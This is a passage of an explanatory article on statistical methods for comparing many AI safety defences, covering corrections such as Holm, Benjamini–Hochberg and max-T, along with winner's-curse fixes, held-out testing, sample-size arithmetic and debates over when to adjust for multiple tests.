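A p-value of 2.9% is fairly strong evidence for one defence chosen in advance. But among 24 useless defences with independent errors, the chance that at least one gets a p-value this low is about 50%.

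The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% risk by the number of tests, so each of 24 defences needs a p-value of at most 0.208%. Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons*, describe two less strict methods, which both start by sorting the p-values from smallest to largest:

- Holm's method divides 5% by 24 for the smallest p-value, by 23 for the next, and so on. It stops at the first p-value above its cutoff. Like Bonferroni, it limits the family-wise error rate.
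- The Benjamini–Hochberg method multiplies 5% by the p-value's position and divides by 24. Researchers find the last p-value at or below its cutoff and accept it and all smaller ones. This limits the false discovery rate.

In this invented example, five defences have p-values below 5% and the other 19 don't.

| Position | p-value | Holm cutoff | Benjamini–Hochberg cutoff |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
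| 1 | 0.100% | 0.208% | 0.208% |
| 2 | 0.212% | 0.217% | 0.417% |
| 3 | 0.500% | 0.227% | 0.625% |
| 4 | 0.800% | 0.238% | 0.833% |
| 5 | 3.000% | 0.250% | 1.042% |

One defence passes under Bonferroni, two under Holm and four under Benjamini–Hochberg. The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee holds for independent tests and for many kinds of positive correlation. A stricter version, Benjamini–Yekutieli, has a guarantee that holds under any correlation, but its cutoffs are about 3.8 times smaller for 24 tests.

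### The max-T permutation test

Holm's method ignores correlations between tests, so it can be stricter than necessary. The max-T permutation test uses the data to find out how large a lead chance can produce. For 24 defences and six metrics, it works as follows:

1. For each prompt, researchers make a grid with a row for each defence and a column for each metric.
2. They calculate how far each defence leads the average defence on each metric, in standard errors. This gives 144 leads.
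3. Within each prompt, they shuffle the defences' names among the 24 rows, keeping the six results in each row together.
4. They recalculate all 144 leads from the shuffled data and record the largest.
5. They repeat steps 3 and 4, say, 10,000 times.
6. The adjusted p-value of a real lead is (1 + the number of shuffles whose largest lead was at least as big) / 10,001.

Shuffling within prompts preserves each prompt's difficulty, because each prompt keeps the same 24 rows of results. Keeping the rows whole preserves the correlation between metrics. If two judges usually agree about an answer, they still do after the shuffle, so a defence that scores well by luck with one judge tends to score well with the other, as it would in the real table.

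Step 2 expresses each lead in standard errors because, as *Max-Rank* (2023) points out, max-T needs statistics on comparable scales. Otherwise, a harmfulness score from 1 to 10 could produce nearly all the largest leads, and a rate between 0 and 1 would have little effect on the maximum.

The shuffle loses the similarity between particular defences, such as two versions of one filter. Yang and Chen use a null that keeps this similarity. They shift every model's scores to the same average, resample the test items, and repeat the selection on each resample.

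If errors are normally distributed, with a correlation of 0.5 between defences and 0.8 between metrics, a defence would need to lead the average by about 9.2 points on the attack success rate to pass max-T at the 5% level. A Bonferroni correction for 144 tests would raise the required lead only slightly, to 9.6 points. With a single metric, the required lead would be 8.1 points.

Evidence on the test's power is mixed. When Otero and colleagues simulated equally good search engines, a similar shuffle test was the only method that kept the family-wise error rate close to 5% at every sample size. But with ten engines and at most 50 queries, it had almost no chance of detecting every real difference. They recommend the Wilcoxon test, which compares paired scores by rank, with a Benjamini–Hochberg correction. This combination had the most power of the corrected tests, and its error rate was close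 to 5% with 50 queries.

By contrast, *Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (2011) found that max-T had nearly the best possible power for a test that limits the family-wise error rate. The two results are compatible because Otero and colleagues used a very strict version, which compares the gap between each pair of systems with the gap between the best and worst systems after each shuffle. Their preferred method also controls a less strict error rate. Researchers who only want to know which defences beat the undefended model can make 24 comparisons instead of testing all 276 pairs of defences.

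### A set of possible winners

*The Leaderboard Lottery* gets its sets of 8 to 35 models from a method called multiple comparisons with the best, which lists the possible winners instead of naming one. Researchers resample the prompts to estimate how far the best system could fall behind the top scorer by chance, then exclude every system that trails the top scorer by more than that. The method needs only each system's score on each prompt.

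In the running example, if the defences' errors have a correlation of 0.5, a defence would stay on the list unless the leader beat it by about 11 points. Since all 24 defences are equally good, each has a 5% chance of being wrongly dropped, so the list would contain about 23 on average. A list this long is correct because the data give no good reason to choose among them.

Rank intervals give similar information about every position. *Rank Confidence Sequences* describes how to derive them from corrected paired tests. If three of 24 defences are significantly better than a given defence and ten are significantly worse, the interval for its true rank is 4 to 14.

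Xu and colleagues instead redraw the test items and rank the systems again each time. On SWE-bench Verified, they drew 268 of the 500 tasks each time, because redrawing all 500 can give misleading results when systems are nearly tied. The two tied leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of redraws, and both had 80% intervals from rank 1 to rank 6. Ordinary resampling can overstate precision. In simulations in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026), it produced intervals that were generally narrower than those from family-wise corrections but usually contained the true rank less often than their stated confidence level.

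The redraws also give a corrected score for the winner. Xu and colleagues tested this correction by ranking systems on half of each benchmark's tasks and rescoring them on the other half. On average, it reduced the error in the winner's score from 2.38 to 0.73 percentage points.

### Rank tests across datasets

When researchers test methods on several datasets, they often use a procedure that the computer scientist Janez Demšar proposed in 2006. They rank the methods on each dataset, average the ranks, and use a Friedman test to check whether the averages differ more than chance would explain. If they do, a Nemenyi test gives the gap in average rank that two methods need to differ significantly:

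critical difference = q × √(k(k + 1) / 6N)

Here k is the number of methods, N is the number of datasets, and q depends on k and the significance level. For 24 methods at the 5% level, q is about 3.64 and the formula simplifies to 36.4/√N. The critical difference is 21 ranks with three datasets and 16 with five, and the largest possible gap in average rank is 23. Even a method that came first on all five datasets would not differ significantly from one that always came 15th.

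Many researchers now replace the Nemenyi test with pairwise Wilcoxon tests and a Holm correction. With N datasets, the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 2/2^N, which is 25% for three datasets and 6.25% for five. A method that wins on all five datasets therefore can't reach the 5% level, even without a correction. If 24 methods are each compared with an undefended model, none can pass Holm's first cutoff with fewer than ten datasets.

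These tests suit fields with many datasets. *An Approach to Multiple Comparison Benchmark Evaluations that is Stable Under Manipulation* (Ismail-Fawaz, Dempster and colleagues, 2023) illustrates them with 108 datasets. A safety team with three to five datasets can test the differences between prompts within each dataset, but that doesn't show whether the ranking would hold on new datasets.

### Repeating the whole search by chance

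A multiple-comparisons correction for the methods in a table doesn't account for methods that researchers tried and dropped. A whole-search null repeats the complete selection process, including those dropped methods, on data in which no method can have real skill.

*Sealed bets on emerging research topics* (Gracia, 2026) applied this to programs that predict which medical topics will grow. Each program named 20 topics a year for six years, making 120 predictions. A prediction succeeded if the yearly number of publications on the topic tripled within three years and reached 100. Random choices among the same candidates would average 26.7 successes.

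Gracia kept the rankings from every method tried, shuffled the outcomes 20,000 times, and selected the best method after each shuffle. The best score in any shuffle was 47. The final program scored 85, so picking the luckiest method can't explain its result. The shuffles may understate the role of luck if related topics tend to grow together, but the gap between 47 and 85 is large.

Selection can still inflate a winning score that luck alone can't explain, so the null doesn't give an unbiased estimate of that score. On an earlier version of the benchmark, Gracia's best combination had 88 successes when chosen with the scores visible and 82 when chosen blind.

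Researchers could test a search for safety methods by shuffling the method names within each prompt and repeating every selection step, including any capability check. But if agents use early results to design later methods, shuffling the final table can't show which methods the agents would have designed after different results.

### Decoys

*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) uses decoys to check explanations for a model's errors. Its procedure, JANUS, starts with a list of yes/no properties of the test questions, such as whether a question is long, and compares the model's error rates on questions with and without each property. Each decoy is a copy of a property with its yes and no labels shuffled among the questions.

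JANUS sets a threshold for the difference in error rates, using the decoys that pass to estimate how many real properties would pass by chance. It accepts a threshold if that estimate is at most 10% of the number of real properties that pass. It then checks those properties on separate questions, where the difference must have the same direction and be at least 10 percentage points.

Repantis and colleagues measured false reports by shuffling the model's errors 50,000 times, so that any pattern a method reported was false. The table shows how often each method reported at least one pattern. Both methods had a target false discovery rate of 10%.

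| Test | Properties | Benjamini–Hochberg | JANUS | Benjamini–Hochberg after held-out check | JANUS after held-out check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Artificial lookup task | 10 | 5.4% | 11.0% | 1.4% | 3.3% |
| MuSiQue | 7 | 6.6% | 9.9% | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 41 | 4.6% | 23.0% | 1.4% | 8.5% |

JANUS did worse on all three, and its worst result by far was on LongBench v2, where it compared 41 properties with only 100 decoys. With so few decoys, a property can usually pass by beating all of them. If all 141 properties and decoys were equally likely to come first, one of the 41 properties would do so by chance 29% of the time. In a separate run, raising the number of decoys from 100 to 1,000 cut false reports after the held-out check from 8.4% to 3.7%.

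On the real data, JANUS and Benjamini–Hochberg gave the same results, confirming six patterns in the artificial task and none in the two public benchmarks. Max-T at the 5% level confirmed three of the six. Decoys therefore had no advantage here over the standard method, though they may help when researchers can't calculate a reliable p-value.

The tests were also too small to detect moderate effects reliably. With 115 to 160 questions, JANUS had an 80% chance of confirming a pattern only if the error rates differed by about 36 to 47 points. It confirmed 15-point differences less than 10% of the time, so its failure to find patterns in the public benchmarks is weak evidence that there are none.

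### Held-out tests and corrected scores

The simplest protection after a search is to test the chosen method on held-out prompts, meaning prompts that played no part in choosing it. The winner's curse doesn't inflate the resulting score, however many methods researchers tried, and a single planned test needs no correction for multiple comparisons. In another LongBench v2 analysis by Repantis and colleagues, one property seemed to lower the error rate by 36 points, but the reduction was only 5 points on held-out questions.

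Testing the chosen method on held-out prompts protects less against false winners if researchers keep reusing the same prompts. Splitting a small dataset also leaves fewer prompts for both choosing and testing the method.

*Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, May 2026) presents SIREN, a procedure designed for programs that search for good prompts. After the search ends, SIREN takes a fixed shortlist of prompts and a set of questions that the search never used. It repeatedly divides these questions in half, uses one half to decide how much weight each prompt gets, and scores the weighted shortlist on the other half. The same questions are therefore used for weighting in some splits and for scoring in others. SIREN averages the results and estimates their uncertainty by randomly reweighting the questions.

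Zhang and colleagues tested SIREN with 11 models, two search programs and two subjects. The winning prompt's ordinary score averaged 1.0 to 3.1 points above the researchers' reference value, depending on the subject and program. SIREN's average error was at most 0.2 points.

This comparison favours SIREN, because the reference value is the score of SIREN's own weighted shortlist. A prompt with 10 points higher accuracy gets only about 11% more weight, so the reference value is close to the shortlist's average. Part of the 1.0 to 3.1 points may therefore be a real advantage of the best prompt. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the figures mix estimation error with differences between reporting rules. A team that plans to use only the top prompt needs an estimate for that prompt.

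SIREN's guarantees also apply only to the finished shortlist. They don't cover how much the result would vary if the search ran again.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, show that the best correction depends on its purpose. Suppose the winning defence has a measured attack success rate of 12% and a true rate of 20%, while the best defence has a true rate of 18%. The winner's measured rate is 8 points below its own true rate and 6 points below the best defence's true rate. Choosing the winner over the best defence raises the true attack success rate by 2 points.

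In one set of simulations, cross-fitting, which selects on some data and scores on the rest, gave the least biased estimates when the options were nearly equal. The uncorrected score did best when the differences were large. It was also the best guide for choosing an option, so someone who only needs to pick a defence can take the one with the best uncorrected score. The correction matters for predicting how well that defence will work.

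### How many prompts it takes

Suppose a defence really lowers the attack success rate from 20% to 15%, and researchers want an 80% chance of detecting this. The number of prompts is

n = V × (z₁ + z₂)² / 0.05²

For a two-sided test at the 5% level, z₁ is 1.96. A Bonferroni correction for 24 defences raises it to 3.08. For 80% power, z₂ is 0.84. V is the variance of the difference on one prompt. If each system gets its own prompts, V is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.85 = 0.2875. If they share prompts and their results have a correlation of 0.5, V falls to about 0.145.

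| | No correction | Corrected for 24 defences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate prompts for each system | 900 | 1,770 |
| Same prompts for every system | 450 | 890 |

Max-T would reduce the number of prompts needed only from 890 to about 830. With the usual 100 prompts, even the paired test would detect this 5-point improvement just 26% of the time without a correction and 4% with one. After correction, 100 prompts are enough to reliably detect a fall from 20% to about 6%.

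Testing in two stages requires far fewer answers. Running 24 defences and the undefended model on 890 prompts takes about 22,000 answers. Running all 25 systems on 100 prompts, then comparing the winner with the undefended model on 450 new ones, takes 3,400. However, if one defence has a true rate of 15% and the others 20%, it would win the first stage only about 44% of the time.

Taking five defences into the second stage is a better compromise. Those five would include the good defence about 83% of the time. With a correction for five tests, the second stage needs about 680 prompts, which brings the total to around 6,600 answers. The overall chance of finding the improvement is roughly two in three.

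### Family-wise error rate or false discovery rate?

The right error rate to control depends on what happens after a positive result. In *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner*, Schultzberg (2026) argues for the family-wise error rate when each false positive leads to a costly decision. He works on product experiments at Spotify and cites an estimate that about 70% of the effects tested in such experiments don't exist. At that rate, even correctly run tests produce false discovery rates of 18% to 25%. Methods that limit the false discovery rate were designed for genetics, where researchers expect many real effects and can tolerate some false positives.

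Otero and colleagues prefer Benjamini–Hochberg because they give more weight to missed improvements. Controlling the false discovery rate suits screening, but a team announcing that a defence works needs stronger protection. If none of the defences works, the choice makes no difference to the error guarantee, because any positive result is false and the false discovery rate equals the family-wise error rate.

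Researchers must also decide which tests to count. In *multiple comparison adjustment*, the US government's Office of Evaluation Sciences (OES) says it corrects for multiple tests when several planned tests support one policy decision, but not for exploratory tests. Schultzberg would count only metrics where success could justify adopting a change. With two such metrics and ten checks for side effects, he divides the 5% significance threshold by two, not 12, because every additional check makes adoption harder.

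That reasoning works for one proposed change. When researchers choose among 24 defences, they still need to count all 24.

### Should the number of tries matter at all?

Some statisticians think the evidence for a result shouldn't depend on how many other results the researcher looked at. They follow the likelihood principle, according to which all the evidence about a hypothesis is in how probable the hypothesis makes the observed data. Under this principle, what the researcher would have done with different data is irrelevant.

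Deborah Mayo, a philosopher of statistics, rejects this in *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?*, arguing that a claim lacks support if little or nothing was done that could have exposed its flaws. She uses the example of a researcher who keeps collecting data until the result is significant. Edwards, Lindman and Savage, who defended the likelihood principle, conceded in 1963 that this researcher "will eventually reject any sharp null hypothesis", even a true one. They still held that the data provide the same evidence as if the researcher had fixed the sample size in advance.

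In the running example, suppose a statistician believes before the test that the true rates of defences vary around 20% with a standard deviation of 4 points, equal to that of the noise. A defence that scores 12% then has an expected true rate of 16%, whether it was the only one tested or the best of 24, because the prior belief already corrects for luck. But if all 24 defences really have a rate of 20%, the estimate of 16% is wrong, and picking the best score makes such errors common. Adjusting for the number of defences tested protects researchers who aren't sure of their prior beliefs.

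Mayo-Wilson (2024), in *Bamboozled by Bonferroni*, questions when and why researchers should adjust for multiple tests. If two hypotheses are related, results about one are evidence about the other and should change beliefs about it. For unrelated hypotheses with separate consequences, he proves that good decisions never require an adjustment. He also objects that standard corrections ignore effect sizes and treat every hypothesis as equally important. But his theorem doesn't cover a typical ranking, because choosing one defence usually means not choosing another.

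Mayo agrees that searching through data can be harmless. Police who compare a criminal's DNA with a whole database know that someone left the DNA, and the test rarely produces a false match. Searching through 24 defences is different because all of them may be ineffective.

Rubin (2024), in *Inconsistent multiple testing corrections*, accepts corrections for a joint claim, such as "at least one of these defences works", but not for a claim about one particular hypothesis. By this rule, a team that set out to test only one of 24 defences wouldn't need to correct for the other 23, but a team that names whichever defence ranked first would, because its claim could have been about any of them.

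### Verdicts that depend on the rivals

Whether a method's result stays significant after correction can change when researchers add other methods to the comparison or remove them. For example, a defence with a p-value of 0.3% passes a Bonferroni correction for ten defences, where the cutoff is 0.5%, but fails it for 24, where the cutoff is about 0.2%.

Ismail-Fawaz and colleagues show that changing which other methods are included can reverse the order of two methods. In their comparison of methods for classifying time series, InceptionTime had a better average rank than DrCIF. After they replaced ResNet with STSF, DrCIF moved ahead and the difference became significant, although neither method's own results had changed. Adding a deliberately weakened version of a method can also improve the original's average rank, so authors could manipulate the table.

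One proposal is a table that compares each pair of methods directly, so that the other methods don't affect the result. Ordering methods by average score instead of average rank also prevents two methods from swapping places when the others change. But dropping the correction for multiple comparisons would remove the protection against luck, and the number of methods compared does affect the chance of a false winner. A better way to guard against manipulation is to fix the list of methods before seeing any results and to report the uncorrected p-values alongside the corrected ones.

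### Which control catches which error?

| Control | Error it catches | What it can miss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random, constant or do-nothing system | The benchmark rewards guessing, blanket refusal or inaction | Luck among methods that beat the chance floor |
| Randomised copy | The procedure works without its supposed information | Luck, if many methods face only one copy |
| Frozen control | Noise between runs looks like a change | Variation from training and from the choice of prompts |
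| Paired comparison | Differences in prompt difficulty hide or mimic a real effect | The number of methods tried |
| Holm correction | At least one false positive among the planned tests | Tests that researchers ran but didn't count |
| Benjamini–Hochberg correction | Too large a share of false positives | Individual false positives |
| Max-T permutation test | The largest of many correlated leads is due to luck | Methods missing from the table |
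| Multiple comparisons with the best | A near-tie looks like a clear win | Flaws in the metric |
| Whole-search null | Trying many methods and keeping the best creates the result | Methods that agents would have designed after different results |
| Decoys | Chance patterns look like explanations | Moderate effects in small samples, and false patterns if decoys are few |
| Held-out test | The winner's score is inflated by selection | Flaws that the new prompts share with the old ones |
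| SIREN | Selection from a shortlist inflates the reported score | Variation between searches, and the top prompt's own score |
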